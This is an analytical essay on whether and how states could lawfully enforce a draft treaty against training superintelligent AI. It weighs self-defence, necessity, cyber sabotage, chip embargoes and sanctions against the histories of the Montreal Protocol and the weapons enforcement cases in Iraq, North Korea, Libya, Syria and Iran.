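Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state must wait until the attack has begun. Many governments and lawyers think it may also act against an imminent attack, usually citing the *Caroline* affair. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned an American steamboat, the *Caroline*, that had been supplying Canadian rebels. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation" (quoted in The Statesman).

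Lawyers disagree about how soon an attack must be expected to count as imminent. The Law Gazette takes it to mean within a few hours or a day. On the loosest interpretation, a state may act in its "last window of opportunity" to stop an attack, even if the attack is further off. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) attributes this interpretation to Israel, Britain and Australia. *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025) reports that Israel used the phrase to defend its strikes on Iran in June 2025. Lawyers still dispute whether those strikes were legal. Most states reject preventive strikes, which are meant to stop a danger that isn't imminent.

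The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty justifies the use of force as self-defence. According to *Article XII*, the treaty's clause on force, published by If Anyone Builds It, Article 51 of the UN Charter may justify "pre-emptive actions" because superintelligence would be so dangerous and arrive so fast. Any member could act on "credible evidence". It would first have to try milder steps, except in emergencies. Those steps might include an appeal to the Security Council, but the member wouldn't need the Council's approval to use force.

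The last-window reading suits this argument fairly well, since it might be impossible to respond once a superintelligence existed. But even that reading requires an attack. Middle East Eye explains that imminence requires both clear evidence that the other state intends to strike and a narrow window in which to stop it. Nora doesn't intend to attack anyone. The disaster the drafters fear would be an accident, or the act of a machine that nobody controls. Many Austrians feared an accident at the Czech nuclear power station at Temelín, near their border, but Article 51 didn't entitle Austria to bomb it. The argument would be stronger against a government building a superintelligence to conquer its neighbours.

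The legal doctrine of necessity fits accidents better. In 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn its oil. No government protested. The International Law Commission, which drafts statements of international law for the UN, cites the bombing as an example of a state taking the only action that could protect it from a grave and imminent peril. But the Commission doesn't accept necessity as an excuse for breaking the most basic rules, including the ban on aggression. Necessity might therefore excuse breaking a trade agreement, but probably not an airstrike on another country.

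Even a strike that the Council authorised would have to obey the laws of war, which allow attacks only on military objectives. A building qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre might qualify if it trained models for the Brazilian army, but might not if it worked on medicines.

### Sabotage by computer

Hacking a data centre is easier to defend legally than bombing it. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered whether the United States could secretly corrupt the data that China uses to train AI. They thought China's AI development was extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack, so the United States couldn't claim self-defence. But they thought corrupting data would probably not be a use of force, in which case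 the United States wouldn't need to claim self-defence.

Sabotage might still break the rule against intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen say this depends on the saboteur's aim. Sabotage that quietly slows a project may be lawful, while sabotage meant to force a government to change its policy may not be. This is awkward for the members of an AI treaty, who would want the government to change its policy.

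Sabotage that causes physical damage is closer to force. A hack that set a data centre on fire, for example, would be hard to distinguish from a small bomb. Many lawyers think Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force, though Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so.

### Three data centres

Suppose Japan joins an AI treaty and secretly trains a forbidden model, Brazil never joins and builds one openly, and Russia, which has a veto in the Security Council, also builds one. None of them is planning an attack.

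| Action | Japan (member) | Brazil (non-party) | Russia (has a veto) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airstrike that the Security Council authorises | Lawful | Lawful | Russia can block it |
| Airstrike under the AI treaty alone | Disputed | Unlawful | Disputed if Russia joined, otherwise unlawful |
| Airstrike in self-defence | Unlawful on most views | Unlawful on most views | Unlawful on most views |
| Hacking that slows the project without physical damage | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
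| Refusing to sell chips | Lawful | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |

Japan's case is the hardest, because members of the treaty would promise not to treat a measured strike under Article XII as aggression. That looks like consent in advance, but lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent to a future attack on itself, and whether it could withdraw that consent once the strike was under way. Turkey made a similar argument when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, citing a 1960 treaty that gave it a right to act to restore the island's constitutional order. Cyprus denied that the treaty allowed an invasion. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

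Brazil has promised nothing, so without its consent the treaty's members would need the Council's approval.

Russia could veto any action against itself, because a Security Council member has to abstain from voting on its own dispute only when the vote concerns peaceful settlement. So could the United States and China, the countries most able to build a superintelligence. After a veto, the UN General Assembly can take up the matter under a procedure called Uniting for Peace. According to Just Security, the Assembly could then plausibly approve force, but this is disputed because the Assembly can normally only make recommendations.

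### Law without police

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that law can be enforced without a police force. Modern states use their own officials and, if necessary, physical force. Other legal systems have left enforcement to outsiders, or have punished people by shutting them out of the benefits of cooperation, which Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting. Their argument answers a sceptic who might agree with Ben Thompson, who told TBPN that the final say belongs to whoever can inflict violence, and conclude that rules no police force enforces are hardly law.

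The members of the Universal Postal Union can enforce its rules without violence. If a country won't handle other members' mail, they can stop exchanging mail with it. Medieval Iceland and the medieval Church also punished people by exclusion, but they are weaker examples because both could use force as well. Iceland had courts but no king or police. When a court declared a man an outlaw, nobody else was allowed to help him, but Icelanders could also kill a full outlaw. The Church excommunicated offenders, and ordinary Christians then had to avoid them, but it could also ask a king to imprison someone who ignored excommunication.

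States also enforce the law through countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an obligation to another state but are lawful because that state broke the law first. A countermeasure must be proportionate, must stop once the other side complies, and can't involve force. In 1978 France objected to an American airline's practice of moving Paris-bound passengers to a smaller plane in London, and sent one flight back to London without letting the passengers off. The United States thought this violated an air agreement, so it ordered French airlines to file their flight schedules. It lifted the order when the two governments agreed to arbitration.

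The United States could use countermeasures, such as suspending a trade concession, against Japan for breaking the AI treaty, but not against Brazil, which never joined it. The United States could still refuse to sell Brazil chips, since countries generally have no right to one another's exports. Trade agreements sometimes limit such refusals, but they usually make exceptions for national security.

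Responding in kind would also be useless. If Japan trained a dangerous model, the United States would hardly make anyone safer by training another. Hathaway and Shapiro discuss the same problem with human rights, where a government can't answer torture with torture. In such cases, a treaty needs some other benefit that its members can withdraw. Hathaway and Shapiro's best environmental example is the Montreal Protocol.

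### How the Montreal Protocol worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to stop making these CFCs for almost all uses by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

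Factories could have moved to countries outside the Montreal Protocol and sold CFCs back to its members. To prevent this, the treaty's trade clause (UNEP, *Article 4*) required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also agreed to ban imports of listed products that contained CFCs. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, partly to avoid losing its markets.

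A non-party could escape the ban by obeying the treaty's limits and submitting data to prove it, so the ban put pressure on countries to stop using CFCs whether or not they signed the treaty. The draft AI treaty refuses chips to non-parties by default. It would be easier to justify to Brazilians if it copied the CFC exemption and let members sell chips to Brazil as long as inspectors could see how Brazil used them.

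China and India wanted help with the cost of replacing CFCs, which they had done little to put into the atmosphere. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol set up a fund to pay poorer countries the extra cost of converting their factories. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

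Members that fell behind usually got help as well as pressure. After Russia warned in 1995 that it would miss the deadline, the other members restricted its exports of the banned chemicals, and donors helped pay to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs in 2000. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* gives projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

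The most serious known case of cheating came to light in May 2018. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that emissions of the gas CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Campaigners then found Chinese factories using it to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials raided illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level, without other members using force or suspending China's trading rights.

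### Would controlling chips work as well?

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban penalized countries that stayed outside the treaty, but joining was also fairly easy. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and people in countries that gave up CFCs still had refrigerators. No substitute for superintelligence would give a government everything it hoped to get from building it. The draft treaty on superintelligence offers continued access to existing AI, which might satisfy a government that wanted better hospitals, but not one that wanted to dominate its rivals.

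Members of an AI treaty could control the supply of chips more tightly than members of the Montreal Protocol could control the supply of CFCs. Many countries could make CFCs, but one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. If a few governments refused to supply a country outside the treaty, it would struggle to find other suppliers. Scher and colleagues warn that this concentration of supply is more likely to weaken the longer governments wait.

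The bigger weakness of a chip embargo is that it leaves a country with the chips it already has. Hathaway and Shapiro observe that outcasting works well when the outcast needs other people to do something, such as deliver its mail. It works badly when the outcast needs only their permission, as when an inspector orders a ship to stay in port but can't stop it from sailing. An embargo therefore works well against a country that needs to buy chips, but badly against one that has already stockpiled them. Suppose Brazil had 10,000 H100 chips when sales stopped. At half their peak speed, they could perform the draft treaty's forbidden 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, and a run a hundred times larger in under four months. The embargo would have to begin before a country had bought many chips, or be combined with inspections.

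Cheating on the AI treaty would also be harder to detect and much more dangerous. CFC-11 drifts into the air, where scientists in other countries can measure it, but a training run leaves no such trace. The ozone layer could survive several years of illegal emissions, so the members had time to find the factories and let China close them. The AI treaty's supporters don't expect to have that much time if someone builds a superintelligence.

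Outcasting works least well against powerful countries. In a dispute over online gambling, the World Trade Organization allowed Antigua and Barbuda to suspend obligations to the United States worth $21 million a year. By 2011 Antigua hadn't done so, and Hathaway and Shapiro think this was partly because the United States supplied 58% of its imports. Brazil would be in a similarly weak position if the United States and China jointly cut off its supply of chips. But if the United States or China left the treaty, the other members would be trying to outcast a country that they needed to trade with, that already had many chips, and that could veto any action by the Security Council.

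## How states have enforced weapons treaties: the case histories

In June 1946, when the Security Council's veto was less than a year old, the United States first proposed a way around it. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, called for an international authority to own or manage every uranium mine and dangerous atomic plant in the world. Countries that broke the rules would face severe penalties, and Baruch insisted there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

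Baruch had added the penalties to an earlier plan from a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. Acheson thought the penalties would add nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union refuse it. He was probably right that they added little. Whatever the treaty said, the great powers could deal with a small country that cheated, and punishing the Soviet Union would have meant a world war.

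The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and he wanted to keep the veto. The commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Stalin might have refused any plan that stopped his scientists while the Americans still had the weapon, so the plan might have failed even without the dispute over the veto. The draft AI treaty avoids that dispute by letting the United States and China keep their vetoes, but this leaves no way to punish either of them.

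### A treaty without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency that employed tens of thousands of people and secretly worked on weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The United States asked Moscow for an explanation but never formally complained to the Council.

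Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Russia let American and British experts visit some of the civilian laboratories but kept them out of the main military ones, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. The programme shrank mainly because the Soviet Union collapsed.

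Pasechnik's defection supports the draft AI treaty's reliance on whistleblowers. But he defected seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, and an AI treaty would be useless if it took that long for a whistleblower to come forward.

### How nuclear inspections work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. Those other members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, inspect their nuclear material. Each government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, inspectors check the amounts, and cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the material between visits.

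If a government breaks its inspection agreement, the IAEA's 35-country board can declare it non-compliant and report it to the Security Council. The NPT itself sets no penalty, and a member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three have built nuclear weapons.

### Iraq

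On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor. Iraq was an NPT member, and inspectors had found no breach. Israel acted alone and said that Saddam Hussein would use the reactor to make bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Even the United States voted for the resolution, but the Council imposed no penalty on Israel.

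Saddam then released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him in charge of a secret effort to enrich uranium. Its staff grew from a few hundred to about 7,000. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq's interest in a bomb had been drifting before the raid, and that the raid turned it into a serious programme. Defenders of the raid answer that Saddam might otherwise have had plutonium by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990. That is possible, but the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium in secret, and French technicians would have been working there.

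In 1991 a coalition authorised by the UN Security Council drove Iraq out of Kuwait. American planners began the air war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty such sites. The Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and kept severe sanctions on Iraq until it complied.

The inspectors in Iraq had powers that no government would normally accept, and their work still took years. In September 1991 Iraqi troops kept one team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it had found documents about the bomb programme. Until 1995, Iraq denied having made biological weapons. American intelligence officers also used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services, which supported Iraqi complaints about spying. The draft AI treaty would put American and Chinese inspectors inside other countries' data centres, so it would invite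 the same suspicion.

The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, accusing it of obstructing their work. They didn't return until November 2002, after the Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. By March 2003 they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and wanted several more months. The United States and Britain could not get the Council to authorise an invasion, so they argued that its earlier resolutions already did. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war, and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, later called it illegal.

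American investigators then searched the country for more than a year and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, apart from some old munitions. Inspections and sanctions had largely worked, but outsiders couldn't be sure because Iraq had lied for years, had destroyed many of its weapons without witnesses, and didn't mind if Iran thought it still had some.

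### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. When inspectors took samples there in 1992, they found evidence that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused to let them examine two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider leaving.

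In June 1994 Bill Clinton's administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon. The Pentagon estimated that a war could cause about half a million military casualties in its first three months, most of them South Korean. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and his visit led to a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years.

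The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, declared its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council unanimously imposed sanctions and kept tightening them until 2017, but North Korea tested five more bombs. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. No state has attacked North Korea's programme.

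### Libya

Libya was also an NPT member when it secretly bought enrichment equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, opened talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. In October the two countries had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. In December Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

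Officials in the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq with Gaddafi's decision to disarm. Others pointed out that he had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s and that the United States was now offering to lift them. Both probably mattered. American crews took the nuclear equipment to Tennessee, international inspectors checked what remained, and the IAEA board praised Libya while reporting its past violations to the UN Security Council. Gaddafi cheated a little. After his fall, the new government found shells filled with mustard gas that he had never declared.

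In 2011 Gaddafi sent troops against an uprising. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft bombed his army until rebels caught and killed him. Russia and China, which had abstained from the vote, complained that NATO had gone far beyond protecting civilians. North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make it easier to invade, and Iran's supreme leader made a similar point. The intervention had nothing to do with the disarmament deal, and the half-assembled equipment Gaddafi gave up might not have saved him. But nobody had promised to protect him after he disarmed, and a government considering disarmament has good reason to ask what will protect it afterwards.

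### Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the United States later identified as a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. As in 1981, Israel acted alone and without going to the IAEA. This time almost no government protested, partly because neither Israel nor Syria wanted to discuss what had been there. Israel didn't admit the raid until 2018. Syria bulldozed the site and allowed inspectors only one visit.

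In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, which Syria should have declared, and reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor.

Chemical weapons became the larger problem after civil war broke out. In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus. Barack Obama threatened to bomb the government's forces, but he struggled to win support in Congress. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the UN Security Council ordered it to cooperate, and ships removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals by June 2014.

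Syria had kept some of its arsenal, and its forces dropped chlorine, an industrial chemical that the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using as a weapon. International investigators blamed the government for several attacks. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at an air base after a sarin attack in April 2017, and it struck again with Britain and France a year later after an attack in Douma. The UN Security Council authorised neither operation. Russia asked it to condemn the second, but only three members voted in favour. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors did not have a government willing to help them until Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

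The agreement still removed far more chemical weapons than the missiles did. It came only after a threat of force, but the threat was paired with an offer that Assad could accept without giving up power.

### Iran's bargain of 2015

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, while a bomb normally needs about 90%. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council passed a series of sanctions when Iran ignored its order to stop enriching uranium.

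In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany. It agreed not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67% for fifteen years and to remove about two thirds of its enrichment centrifuges. Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes more than half the work of enriching it to weapons grade, so the deal also limited how much enriched uranium Iran could keep. The American government estimated that these limits raised the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions.

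The negotiators also found an answer to Baruch's veto problem. If any party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member, such as Britain, could veto that vote and bring the sanctions back, and Russia could not use its own veto to prevent this.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Donald Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Israel had also just revealed documents it had stolen from a Tehran warehouse, which described nuclear weapons work that Iran had always denied. These were reasons to seek a better agreement, but Trump restored American sanctions without having one. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the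 limits. From 2021 it enriched uranium to 60%, which takes nearly all of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

The later use of force against Iran can't simply count as enforcement of the 2015 deal, since the United States had abandoned it first. But Iran's separate inspection agreement under the NPT was still in force, and Iran had failed for years to explain uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites.

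### The strikes of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance over those traces. DW reported a vote of 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant, which it declared to the IAEA the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the Isfahan plant on June 13, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

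Israel hit nuclear sites in Iran and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. A week later the United States dropped its largest conventional bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant deep underground, and also struck Natanz and Isfahan. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, notes that neither government presented intelligence showing that Iran had decided to build a nuclear weapon. When Israel attacked, American and Iranian negotiators were about to meet for a sixth round of talks.

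The IAEA's finding did not authorise the Israeli or American strikes. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. French President Emmanuel Macron said that he shared the aim of keeping Iran from getting a bomb but that "there is no legality" in the American strikes. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, was more approving, saying that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone.

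A leaked report by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the damage had delayed Iran's nuclear program by perhaps a few months. The Pentagon later said one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said many years. The White House issued a statement headed *Iran's Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025). Some of the disagreement was about what to measure. Rebuilding three large plants might take years, but Iran wouldn't need all of them to finish enriching uranium that was already at 60%.

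The strikes stopped Iran's known uranium enrichment. Iranian officials said later in 2025 that the country was no longer enriching because of the damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The stockpile probably survived. Before the war, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

Iran also stopped cooperating with the inspectors. Its parliament passed a law forbidding cooperation until the government had assurances that its sites and scientists would be safe. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed on a way to restart inspections, but Britain, France and Germany had already triggered the return of UN sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the sanctions came back on September 28 and that Iran said it would suspend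 the agreement. Grossi told the IAEA board that inspectors did return to many of the undamaged sites that autumn (IAEA, 2025).

The mechanism for getting around the veto worked, and Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. But negotiators can't make a great power carry out a rule that takes effect without its approval. Both countries denied that the sanctions were legally in force, and a year later the UN committee responsible for them was paralysed, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026).

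### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, during negotiations. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Most of the targets that the Associated Press lists in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) were military, including missile sites and airfields. Strikes in March put a heavy-water plant at Khondab out of operation. In early April a projectile fragment killed a worker at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026).

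Iran attacked targets in the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April and a memorandum that the U.S. and Iranian presidents signed on June 17. Iran repeated its promise never to build nuclear weapons and agreed to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, by a method still to be settled. The United States agreed to end all its sanctions on Iran. The two governments gave themselves 60 days to negotiate the rest, but the ceasefire broke down within about two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026).

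The war killed thousands of people but seems to have changed the nuclear programme much less than the strikes of 2025 did. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) concludes that the war did not fundamentally alter the programme's status. That conclusion is unsurprising from a group that campaigns for negotiated arms control and calls both attacks illegal, but the IAEA's reports also indicate that Iran still has its nuclear material and won't let anyone check it.

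### What inspectors know now

In June 2026 the IAEA board resolved that the agency could not verify that Iran had kept its nuclear material out of weapons (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). On September 9 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against the measure and can veto any action by the Council. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). That would be enough for four bombs by the agency's standard.

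IAEA inspectors have not entered any of the bombed sites since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they inspected only Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting. They still don't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains any uranium. The IAEA has also noticed regular traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where it thinks Iran keeps its most enriched material.

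Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. That may be an excuse, and Iran's inspection agreement doesn't allow it to suspend its obligations. But a government whose inspected sites have become targets has a reason to keep the next one secret. Iran also complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its programme.

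By December the talks had stalled. Trump said the United States didn't need a deal and that he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer". Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

A defender of the strikes can fairly say that Iran had three working enrichment plants in June 2025, has none known to be working now, and has not tested a bomb. But the strikes also killed people, and inspectors can no longer count the uranium, as they could before. Supporters of an AI treaty should worry about a similar outcome. Bombing a data centre would destroy the chips, but someone could carry the finished model out on a hard drive, and that country's government would have less reason to let inspectors look for it.

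### How often force upheld a treaty

Leaving out sabotage, smaller raids and attacks during the Iran–Iraq War, states used force ten times in these histories.

| Year and target | Who decided to use force | What an international body had already found |
|---|---|---|
| 1981, Iraq | Israel | No breach |
| 1991, Iraq | Security Council | Invasion of Kuwait |
| 1998, Iraq | United States and Britain | Obstruction of UN inspectors |
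| 2003, Iraq | United States, Britain and allies | Failure to account for old weapons |
| 2007, Syria | Israel | No breach until 2011 |
| 2011, Libya | Security Council | Attacks on civilians |
| 2017, Syria | United States | Use of chemical weapons |
| 2018, Syria | United States, Britain and France | Use of chemical weapons |
| 2025, Iran | Israel and United States | Breach of its nuclear inspection agreement |
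| 2026, Iran | Israel and United States | Breach of its nuclear inspection agreement |

In four of the ten cases (Syria in 2017 and 2018, and Iran in 2025 and 2026), an international body had already found the target in breach of a weapons treaty it had joined, or of the inspection agreement that the treaty required. Neither the Security Council nor the treaty's members authorised force in any of the four, and the force did not clearly bring the target back into compliance in any of them. Of all ten cases, the Council authorised force in two, for reasons unrelated to a weapons treaty. One state decided alone in three, and two or more states acted without the Council's authorisation in the other five. The ten cases therefore include no example of what the draft AI treaty describes, in which members use measured force under the treaty's own rules and the violator then complies.

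The best result from an unauthorised strike came in 2007, when Israel bombed a Syrian reactor that Syria never rebuilt. But Israel's similar raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor seems to have made Iraq try harder to get nuclear weapons. Iraq had oil money and a large scientific staff, while Syria depended on North Korean builders and was in a civil war four years after the strike. With only two raids and so many differences between the countries, nobody can say how much the raids contributed to the different outcomes, and nobody can observe what Iraq would have done without the raid.

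These cases also make enforcement look harder than it is, because they are famous for what went badly wrong and leave out the successes. South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plutonium plant in the 1970s, and Taiwan closed a secret weapons programme in 1988, both under quiet American pressure. Each depended on the United States for its defence, so Washington could threaten to withdraw that protection.

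Most of the targets were governments, whereas an AI ban would mainly apply to companies. The few businesspeople in these histories faced ordinary courts. In 1990 a German court sentenced Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen to five years in prison because his company had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant. In 2005 a Dutch court sentenced the trader Frans van Anraat to fifteen years for selling Saddam Hussein the ingredients of mustard gas. Other states did not need to use military force against Germany or the Netherlands to stop these men, because both governments were willing to prosecute. But both men had already supplied their customers, and van Anraat had lived safely in Baghdad for years under Saddam's protection.

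## Statistical studies and formal models of treaty enforcement

Most treaties never cause a crisis, so the fights over Iraq and Iran are a poor guide to how treaties usually work. The American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations keep almost all of their international obligations almost all of the time. Other writers have repeated his claim for decades, although nobody has counted how often nations comply. If it is true, an AI treaty might need technical advisers more than penalties.

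### Do countries comply because treaties ask little?

The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes came close to that view in *On Compliance* (1993). They admit that nobody can test Henkin's claim. Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia while it invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to measure its overall compliance. But they think people who write treaties do better to assume that governments generally mean to comply. Governments negotiate treaties that suit them, and afterwards officials find it easier to follow a rule than to recalculate the national interest every time the rule applies.

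Chayes and Chayes argue that countries often break treaties because they have misread an ambiguous text, lack the money or staff to comply, or have been through an economic upheaval. They think punishment would do little good in such cases, and favor settling the dispute, offering help, and making each country's conduct easier for the others to see.

They also warn that a treaty can fail even when its members comply. Members of the international whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if everyone obeyed a compute threshold that better algorithms had made useless.

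Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but argue that governments can achieve this by signing treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They illustrate the point with a school board member who cuts music budgets, goes to some concerts, and hears no more wrong notes than in a district that kept its rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play.

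The SALT II agreement of 1979 let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues doubt that even the Montreal Protocol changed much, citing economists who thought it mostly wrote down CFC cuts that countries were already prepared to make. That may be true of the first cuts, but it is less convincing for the later ones, which poorer countries made with money from the protocol's fund.

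More demanding treaties seem harder to enforce. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and Japan and Italy both deliberately built cruisers about 20% heavier than they had announced. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they agreed to deeper cuts in tariffs and other barriers. Under the old rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, but governments removed that veto when they set up the World Trade Organization.

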